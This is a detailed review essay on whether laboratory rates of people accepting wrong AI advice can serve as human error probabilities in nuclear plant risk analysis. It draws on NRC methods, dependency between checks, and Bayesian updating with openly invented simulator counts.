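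Researchers often summarise the literature as showing that novices follow too much advice and experts too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) gives much the same summary and adds that ignoring advice can make experts less accurate.

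The tutoring study and a 2024 bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues both fit this summary. *AI Knows Best?* cites the bird experiment as finding that non-experts were more prone to overreliance, yet Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge in that experiment as a negative influence on appropriate reliance. Both descriptions could be right if people who knew more about birds rejected more of the advice, including the correct advice, as the tutors did. Liu found a similar trade-off among the non-experts in the art task, where people who did well despite misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right.

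Studies in this area also use "expert" to describe very different people. In the 2026 paper on abstention, where AI systems sometimes decline to give advice, an "expert" is anyone who considers themselves one. The bird experiment recruited crowdworkers, some of whom knew more about birds than others. Neither group is a good stand-in for people who have passed a licensing exam. Confidence without skill could produce the same reluctance to follow advice, and the tutors' unaided scores suggest this may be possible even for people with professional training.

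How experts work with AI may be more informative than how often they agree with it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals. Those with more expertise more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while those with less more often pasted the output into their work after a superficial look. Experts should therefore be better at catching mistakes, but the study does not report how many wrong recommendations people accepted. The careful ways of working also had a drawback, because people who kept a better understanding of the work tended to complete less of it.

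### What else differs between a job and an online study

An employer can test applicants and dismiss people who make too many mistakes, while almost anyone can join an online study. Berger and colleagues found that people who are more accurate alone are also more accurate with AI, so selection should lower acceptance of wrong advice if the employer selects for skill at the task. In the 2024 face-matching experiment, too, participants who did well with the simulated system had mostly been good at matching faces without it. But officers at one passport office ranged from 57% to 95% correct, so the office had evidently not selected them for that skill. None of these studies measured how much selection changes the acceptance rate.

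Accountability could make people check advice more, because they may have to explain a mistake, or less, because following an approved system can be easier to defend than overruling it. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more responsible.

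People who work with a system for months also learn about its past failures, from experience or from colleagues. If they know it fails on a certain kind of case, they should accept its advice less often on those cases. A long record of success should make them more likely to accept all its advice, including the next error. Lay experiments have tested small versions of this with feedback and found both effects. In a chess experiment included in Liu's reanalysis, the AI's advice was good at first and then became worse. Players' performance fell sharply and only partly recovered over the next ten trials. Professionals who have learned to rely on a good system could be similarly slow to notice that its advice has become worse, but the tutoring study can't test this because its participants had never used the AI before.

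Workplace procedures could also affect acceptance. Requiring an independent check before anyone acts on the advice should lower it, and requiring staff to justify every departure from the system should raise it. The closest procedure that researchers have tested on lay people is making them answer before they see the advice, which has had mixed results. Professionals may also not follow a new procedure as written. The 2025 study of designers cites evidence that people with established routines have difficulty fitting AI into them.

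Most participants in these experiments decide alone. A colleague's check should reduce the number of wrong recommendations accepted, unless each person leaves the checking to the other. Raees and Papangelis list two experiments, both with crowdworkers, in which second opinions improved appropriate reliance. But a colleague's check helps less than it might seem, because people often make the same mistakes as the AI even without seeing its advice, as the tie-breakers in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues did.

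Most of these differences could raise or lower the rate, depending on the workplace. Professionals have more to lose than lay participants, but that doesn't necessarily mean they accept wrong advice less often.

### Careless participants, excluded ones and ones with a chatbot

The results for lay participants are also uncertain, because, as Raees and Papangelis warn, experiments may fail to capture people's reliance if participants put in little effort. Carelessness can raise or lower the measured rate, depending on what careless people do. Suppose attentive people accept 60% of wrong recommendations on a two-option task, and one participant in ten pays no attention. If the careless participants click at random, they accept 50%, and the measured rate falls only to 59%. If they copy the AI every time, they accept 100%, and the rate rises to 64%. Copying is easy when the advice appears alongside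 the case. When people have to answer before seeing the advice, the easiest thing is to keep their first answer, so carelessness lowers the rate at which they switch to the AI's answer.

In the tutoring study, a few participants disconnected midway, did something else and came back. The researchers removed extreme times from their analysis of speed, which seems to have left 58 of the 95 people with complete data, but they kept all 95 in the acceptance rates. Both the tutors and the Prolific participants worked online, so inattention may have affected both groups.

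The rule researchers use to exclude careless participants can also bias the overreliance rate. The meal experiment excluded people who too often removed an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. This rule excludes people who click at random, but it would not exclude someone who copied every suggestion, because the AI always suggested removing an ingredient that was there. The remaining sample may therefore contain a larger share of copiers than the original, which would make the overreliance rate too high. Excluding people for low accuracy has the opposite effect if the accuracy score includes questions on which the AI was wrong, because it removes the people who accepted the most wrong advice.

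A newer concern is that participants may consult a language model of their own. If the experimenters scripted the errors, as in the meal task, a participant's chatbot will often give the right answer, which will lower the overreliance rate. But if the advice came from a language model, the chatbot may make the same mistake and seem to confirm it.

The tutoring study provides some evidence that models often make the same mistakes. When the researchers combined three versions of GPT-4 by majority vote, accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 88.9%, but it would have reached about 95% if their mistakes had been independent. A Prolific participant who asked ChatGPT about a wrongly labelled response would therefore often have received the same wrong answer. In the version without AI, such answers would have raised the "unaided" error rate and made the advice look less harmful than it was.

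Professionals, like crowdworkers, may use chatbots during an experiment, but an experimenter can supervise a tutor or radiologist in person, which is harder to do with a remote crowdworker whose other browser tabs are hidden.

### How realistic are the tasks?

Using trained participants would not help much if the task little resembled a real decision. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the decision-making tasks in recent experiments. They argue that the field largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decisions. An unofficial online summary of the paper, on CHI 2026 map, gives the number of studies as 56 and quotes the reviewers' caution that they may have missed some.

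Raees and colleagues also conclude that people's engagement is "a precious commodity" for relying on advice, and that it involves trade-offs. Unrealistic tasks could lower or raise engagement. A participant who doesn't care about imaginary loans may accept whatever the AI recommends. But a session of 30 varied puzzles may be more engaging than hundreds of routine cases in a working week. If so, laboratory studies would underestimate how often people accept wrong advice at work.

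The subject of a task is a poor guide to its realism. In the companion review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis classify two by Swaroop and colleagues both as drug prescription, under "critical domains", and as logic puzzles, under leisure. The patients in the 2024 experiments were the aliens with their own treatment rules, so a pharmacist's training would not have been relevant.

According to the same review, about half of the 22 papers acknowledge that recruiting lay people, or giving them tasks unrelated to their expertise, limits what the results can show. Recruiting professionals for those tasks would help little, because an experiment can reveal the effect of training only if training improves performance on the task. Even a task from the participants' own profession may not meet that condition, as the tutors' scores without AI suggest.

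## Can a laboratory rate serve as a human error probability?

A laboratory overreliance rate is a poor substitute for the error probability of a trained operator. A safety analyst with no better data can use it as a rough starting estimate, but should give more weight to observations of operators in a simulator, even if there are only a few dozen.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses human error probabilities to estimate the risk from nuclear plants. For this purpose, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra collected error rates from nuclear plants, other industries and psychology experiments in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. In their draft, which has data up to June 2020, they warn that nobody had independently verified the figures, so the figures are better used as illustrations than as inputs to a safety case. The final version came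 out in January 2025 and a handbook verifying it in July, according to the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2025).

Like a human error probability, an overreliance rate divides errors by opportunities to make them. To use it for a plant, an analyst has to assume four things:

1. A participant who accepts wrong advice is making the same error that an operator would make.
2. The working conditions match, or the analyst can correct for the differences.
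3. The people match, or the analyst can correct for the differences.
4. The rate is precise enough for the decision that depends on it.

### Is it the same error?

In an experiment, a participant picks an answer and the trial ends. In a plant, accepting wrong advice is usually one step in a longer event. An operator might accept a wrong diagnosis, see a temperature move the wrong way and correct the mistake before it does any harm. Another might reject the wrong advice and still act too late. The NRC's method therefore combines two probabilities:

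*probability of failure = 1 − (1 − probability of an error in the task) × (1 − probability of running out of time)*

If these are 20% and 10%, the probability of failure is 28%. An overreliance rate can supply only part of the first number.

One argument for using laboratory data is that people do the same kind of thinking in different jobs. The NRC's method sorts errors by whether people failed to detect something, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action or coordinate with other teams. Xing and colleagues use pilots' mistakes in repeating radio messages as evidence about failures of understanding in general. They also report that results from controlled experiments were consistent with results from complex nuclear simulations. This is a reasonable case for using a laboratory rate to estimate how often people accept wrong advice, but not for estimating how often a nuclear plant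 gets into trouble.

Professional crews can be misled. Xing and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which a plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The crews' procedure used a water level of 12% as the signal to start emergency cooling. Two of the three level gauges were faulty and would read steadily just above 12% even when the real level was zero. Seven of the ten crews failed to start the cooling before the steam generators dried out. Fourteen teams of analysts had studied the scenario, but most did not identify the misleading information as a main cause of failure and predicted much lower error probabilities.

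The 70% isn't an overreliance rate, because the gauges gave a false reading instead of a recommendation and a complicated step in the procedure was keeping the crews busy. With only ten crews, the 95% interval also runs from about 35% to 93%. But an analyst who assumes professional operators will rarely follow wrong information should explain why these crews did.

### Errors when the AI gives no warning

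Most laboratory rates cover only commission errors. An AI that monitors a plant can also fail to report a problem, leaving the operator to notice it without help. The overreliance rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

An analyst can't assume that people follow wrong advice as often as they miss problems the AI fails to mention. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong directives but missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Busy people also have more opportunity to miss something. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete for their attention. Most lay participants have only one task, which is to judge the case in front of them. Omission errors therefore need a separate estimate, preferably from a simulator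 in which the AI sometimes fails to warn people who are busy with something else.

### Correcting for different conditions

Analysts often have to estimate an error probability for conditions that nobody has tested. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set out the NRC's method for doing this. It starts with a base probability, then adds an increase for each unfavourable condition, such as poor lighting or time pressure:

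*adjusted probability = base probability × [1 + (weight 1 − 1) + (weight 2 − 1) + …]*

A weight is the error rate under a condition divided by the error rate without it. If a distraction doubles the error rate, its weight is 2. The full formula also has factors for recovery from errors and for conditions that affect each other, both normally set to 1.

Adding the effects of inexperience and task complexity works well on one example in the 2020 data. Experienced drivers made errors on 12% of simple tasks and 25% of complex ones, while inexperienced drivers made errors on 21% of simple tasks. Adding the two increases to the 12% baseline predicts a 34% error rate for inexperienced drivers on complex tasks, close to the observed 32%. Multiplying the baseline by the weights for inexperience (21/12) and complexity (25/12) predicts 44%.

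Combining the separately measured effects of two conditions can badly underestimate the error rate. In one experiment, pilots read aircraft dials under different levels of light and acceleration. In bright light, they misread 7% of the dials at both 2 g and 4 g, so acceleration seemed to make no difference. In much dimmer light, they misread 20% at 2 g and 45% at 4 g. An analyst who had tested each condition separately would have predicted 20% for dim light at 4 g, not 45%, whether by adding or multiplying the effects. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that conditions may not combine according to any single rule. The NRC later paid a national laboratory, PNNL, to evaluate the technical basis for the form of its correction.

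Overreliance rates are also so high that the formula can predict error probabilities above 100%. In the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, time pressure raised the rate from 41% to 59%, so its weight is 1.44. Applying that weight to the 64% rate from the meal experiment gives a prediction of 92%. If a second condition that doubles errors is also present, the formula predicts 156%.

Multiplying the odds instead of the probability keeps the result below 100%. Time pressure roughly doubled the odds of accepting bad advice in the alien experiment, and doubling the odds raises a probability of 64% to about 78%. But the analyst would still be assuming that a deadline affects a control-room crew as much as it affects people choosing medicines for aliens. The analyst would do better to treat the experiment as a reason to expect more errors under time pressure, without specifying how many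 more.

### AI errors are much rarer at work

Experimenters make the AI wrong unusually often because studying rare errors takes many trials. If an AI is wrong once in 200 recommendations, researchers have to show people 20,000 recommendations to see how they respond to 100 wrong ones. At that rate, an operator who receives ten recommendations per shift will see a wrong one about once every 20 shifts.

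An analyst cannot apply the share of *all* decisions in which participants accepted an error to another system, because that share depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and participants who received explanations with the advice accepted 64% of the wrong suggestions, so they accepted an error on 16% of all questions. If the AI were wrong only once in 200 questions, the same acceptance rate would give 0.32%, which is 50 times lower.

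The acceptance rate itself may also change, probably upwards. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations has good reason to expect another, and people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became easier to persuade after learning that a chatbot had always been right. Checking would also catch an error less often, in one case out of 200 if the AI is 99.5% accurate, compared with one in five if it is 80% accurate.

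Higher stakes may partly offset this, since an operator has stronger reasons to check than a participant who might earn a few cents. An employer can also plant wrong recommendations in training so that operators get used to looking for them. But until someone tests operators with an AI that is almost always right, an analyst should allow for a higher acceptance rate than in the laboratory.

### Students in place of operators

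The NRC's data collection does not exclude evidence from people who aren't operators. Xing and colleagues rank sources by how practical they are for estimating error probabilities:

1. Operating records and simulator data from nuclear plants
2. Operating records from other industries
3. Experiments in the research literature
4. Judgements by nuclear experts
5. Data without a specific context, such as rankings of the causes of errors

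Experiments with crowdworkers would rank third, above expert judgement. But Xing and colleagues say that an analyst assessing a well-trained control-room crew following emergency procedures may use only data from operators' simulator training and leave out experiments on college students. If no nuclear data exist, they consider data from other fields better than none. Their view allows an analyst to use a laboratory rate as a last resort, but it isn't evidence that the rate is accurate.

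The NRC has also tested students itself, because operators are hard to recruit. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes its work with the University of Central Florida, in which college students stand in for operators in studies of control-room design. Idaho National Laboratory uses simplified simulators that students can learn quickly. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) analysed how professional and student operators differed on one of these simulators. *Human Performance Analysis Depending on Operator Expertise* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2022) also compared the two groups, using a simplified simulator and a more complex one. In related work at the laboratory, students became about as accurate as operators after repeated trials.

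These results support using students who have learned a simplified version of the operator's job. They give much less support to using people who judge hotel reviews, because those people have learned nothing about the plant. Two groups can run a simulator equally accurately and still differ in how often they accept wrong advice.

The tutoring study is weak evidence for adjusting a lay rate to account for training. Professional tutors accepted 66% of the wrong labels and lay people 76%, which would suggest multiplying a lay rate by 0.87. But the data were compatible with almost no difference between the groups, and experience of teaching maths may not have the same effect as experience of running a reactor. It would be more honest to leave the central estimate alone and widen the range around it.

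### How precise does the rate need to be?

*Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes the ideal data as the same people repeating the same task thousands of times in an identical context. Overreliance experiments fall far short of this, sometimes giving each person only three wrong recommendations.

However, analysts routinely work with imprecise numbers. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, used made-up data to estimate how much uncertainty the NRC's method might involve. They measured it as the ratio of an error probability's 95th percentile to its 5th. This ratio was between 1.9 and 3.6 in their three examples, which they consider comparable to the uncertainty in other inputs to a risk assessment. It could reach 5 to 10 where a condition had fewer than three data entries. They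 used a simplified version of the NRC's model and describe the results as preliminary.

By that standard, laboratory rates are not too imprecise to use. The highest rate in the comparison of recent experiments, 76%, is less than four times the lowest, 20%. But the spread between laboratory tasks doesn't include the error from applying a laboratory rate to a plant, which could be much larger. In the 2020 data, error rates ranged from 0.0001 for tasks that people performed often to 0.33 for tasks they hardly ever performed. Averaging more experiments on hotel reviews would make the laboratory estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the error from applying that estimate to a reactor.

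### From wrong advice to errors per decision

An overreliance rate is conditional on the AI being wrong. To find how often an operator will accept an error in ordinary work, an analyst has to multiply it by the probability that the AI makes one:

*accepted errors per decision = probability that the AI is wrong × share of its wrong recommendations that the person accepts*

Suppose the AI is wrong once in 200 recommendations, a probability of 0.005. The table shows the result for three acceptance rates, before and after a second person catches half of the accepted errors.

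| Share of wrong advice accepted | Accepted errors per decision | After a second person catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 64% | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 100% | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |

At 200 decisions a day, an acceptance rate of 20% means one accepted error every five days before the second check, and a rate of 64% means about three.

The analyst has to use the overreliance rate for this calculation, not the switch rate. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, the overreliance rate was about 55%, which would give 0.00275 accepted errors per decision. The switch rate was about 20%, which would give 0.001.

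The calculation also leaves out errors from rejecting correct advice, which people receive far more often than wrong advice. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people rejected 6% of the correct verdicts shown beside the faces and accepted 28% of the wrong ones. With an AI that is wrong once in 200 times, the same rates would produce about 0.06 errors per decision from rejecting correct advice and 0.0014 from accepting wrong advice, though people might reject less advice from such an accurate AI. Whether these errors belong in a safety assessment depends on their consequences, since wrongly shutting down a pump may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another.

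### When the AI and the person make the same mistake

Multiplying the AI's error probability by an acceptance rate is correct only if people would accept that share of *this* AI's wrong recommendations. Using a person's average error rate instead can make the result too low, because the AI's mistakes may fall on difficult cases. Suppose the AI's error probability is 0.005 and a checker working alone is wrong in 10% of all cases. Multiplying the two gives 0.0005 errors per decision. If the checker is wrong in half of the cases where the AI is wrong, the result is 0.0025, five times as high.

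This is a realistic worry, since the unaided tie-breakers in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues made the AI's mistakes about half the time.

The second person's check has the same problem. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 mistakes, 500 obvious and 500 subtle. Anyone who sees a mistake has a 10% chance of accepting it if it is obvious and a 90% chance if it is subtle.

| Type of mistake | Made by the AI | Accepted by the first person | Also accepted by the second person |
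|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 410 |

Each person would accept half of the 1,000 mistakes if they saw all of them, and 410 get past both. An analyst who multiplies 50% by 50% would expect only 250. The two people never talk to each other, but the second catches only 18% of what the first missed because most of the remaining mistakes are subtle. If the second person also knows that a colleague has approved the recommendation, they may catch even fewer.

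Human reliability analysts look for dependency between an original error and the later check that might catch it. Xing and colleagues describe a plant where staff left safety valves closed after a test, and operators found the mistake the next day while following a different procedure. Xing and colleagues treat the discovery as independent of the original mistake, partly because different people had probably made the check. In the same review of 17 plant errors, staff found 12 before anyone needed the equipment, nine through scheduled tests and three by chance.

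It would be a mistake to use 12 out of 17 as the success rate of a colleague who looks at the same AI recommendation on the same screen. A check is more likely to be independent if the second person uses other evidence, such as instrument readings the AI did not process, and sees that evidence before the recommendation. The NRC is still working on its guidance, and in November 2025 it asked for public comment on how to analyse dependency (*Research Information Letter Report*, 2025). Its existing model deals with dependency between two human actions, so an analyst would have to extend it to cover an AI and a person.

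### What an analyst can do with a laboratory rate

The safest calculation assumes that the operator accepts every wrong recommendation, so it needs no laboratory rate. The rate of accepted errors then equals the AI's own error rate, which is 0.005 per decision in the example. If the plant is safe enough at this upper limit, the analyst doesn't need to know how often people catch the AI's mistakes. Using a 64% acceptance rate instead would lower the result by only about a third. Misjudging the AI's error rate could matter more, since an AI that is wrong once in 50 decisions would make four times as many errors. The limit covers only commission errors, so errors that people make after correct advice or no warning must be added separately.

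If the plant isn't safe enough when the analyst assumes that operators accept all wrong advice, the analyst has to justify a lower acceptance rate. Laboratory results can then define a wide range of plausible rates, but they can't provide a minimum, because trained operators with good instruments might accept almost no wrong advice.

Laboratory experiments can also show whether a condition is likely to raise or lower the error rate. When studies had linked a condition to worse performance without measuring its effect on error rates, the NRC's staff gave it a weight of 1.1 or 1.2, depending on the kind of evidence, until better data became available. An analyst could likewise add a small increase for time pressure. The evidence on cognitive forcing is too mixed to justify even a small reduction when people must answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, because this design raised overreliance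 in one experiment and lowered it in another.

Experts can adjust the estimate for what they know about the plant. For an earlier NRC method, six specialists followed a formal procedure to estimate how often control-room crews would make particular errors. They estimated a 25% probability that a trained crew whose members check each other's work would dismiss or discount critical data if it had already formed a wrong idea of the situation. Wrong advice from an AI could easily give a crew such an idea, so the 25% figure is at least as relevant to a control room as a rate from the meal experiment, although it is still an opinion. An expert who lowers a laboratory rate from 50% to 25% should state the reason, such as independent instruments, and give a range that reflects how little is known.

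### A worked update with simulator data

Bayesian updating is a standard way to combine a rough initial estimate with new data. The analyst first expresses the laboratory evidence as a prior, which is a range of possible acceptance rates with a probability for each. Simulator results then shift those probabilities towards the rate at which operators accept wrong recommendations in the simulator.

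For a rate, the arithmetic is simple. The analyst treats the prior as a number of imaginary recommendations, some of them accepted, and adds the real counts:

*updated rate = (accepted in the prior + accepted in the simulator) ÷ (total in the prior + total in the simulator)*

A wide prior might carry the same weight as seeing operators accept two out of four wrong recommendations. Its average is 50%, and 90% of its probability lies between about 14% and 86%, which easily covers the published laboratory rates. A much narrower prior might carry the same weight as seeing 64 acceptances out of 100, which treats 100 of the decisions in the meal experiment as if operators had made them.

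The simulator counts in the table below are invented. In each row, operators accept 15% of the AI's wrong recommendations.

| Invented simulator result | Estimate from the wide prior | Estimate from the confident prior |
|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 50% | 64% |
| 3 of 20 accepted | 21% | 56% |
| 12 of 80 accepted | 17% | 42% |
| 30 of 200 accepted | 16% | 31% |

With the wide prior, the first update is (2 + 3) ÷ (4 + 20) = 21%. The laboratory evidence has only 4 ÷ 24 = 17% of the weight after 20 observations, and about 5% after 80. Radziszewski and Sakurahara started with every error probability between 0 and 100% equally likely, except that worse conditions could not have lower probabilities than better ones. A uniform prior for the acceptance rate would give 18% after the same 20 observations, so the laboratory results would have changed the estimate by only 3 points.

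The confident prior is a serious mistake because, even after 200 observations of operators, its estimate is twice the rate they showed in the simulator. A large laboratory sample precisely measures how lay people behave on one task, but the analyst is mostly uncertain about whether operators behave the same way. The meal experiment collected 663 decisions on wrong suggestions across its designs, and counting each as an observation of an operator would have made the problem much worse.

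Twenty observations leave a lot of uncertainty. With the wide prior, the 90% range for the acceptance rate after the first update is about 9% to 35%. If the AI is wrong once in 200 decisions, this gives between 0.0005 and 0.0018 accepted errors per decision, with an average of 0.001. After 80 observations, the range for the acceptance rate narrows to about 10% to 24%.

These figures assume that each response is independent. If four crews each see five wrong recommendations, the analyst should give the 20 responses less weight than 20 independent ones. The simulated mistakes also have to resemble the AI's real ones. Operators in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, so they may check advice more carefully than on an ordinary shift.

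The NRC already has a system that could collect such counts. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) describes software that records how operators perform in simulator training. Xing and colleagues report that, in the software's data up to April 2019, operators performed unsatisfactorily on 8 of 69 diagnosis tasks in anomalous scenarios and on 1 of 92 decision-making tasks. These counts do not measure how often operators accept wrong AI advice, but trainers could measure that by adding an AI to the simulator and scripting some of its recommendations to be wrong.

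Radziszewski and Sakurahara warn that existing data are relatively sparse for the more digital and automated reactors that companies are now designing. They searched for studies of microreactors published from 2020 to 2025 and found eight that estimated human errors in some form. Only one of the eight used a formal method of human reliability analysis, and it used only the method's base probabilities. The error counts in their own paper are synthetic, so they do not make up for the lack of data.
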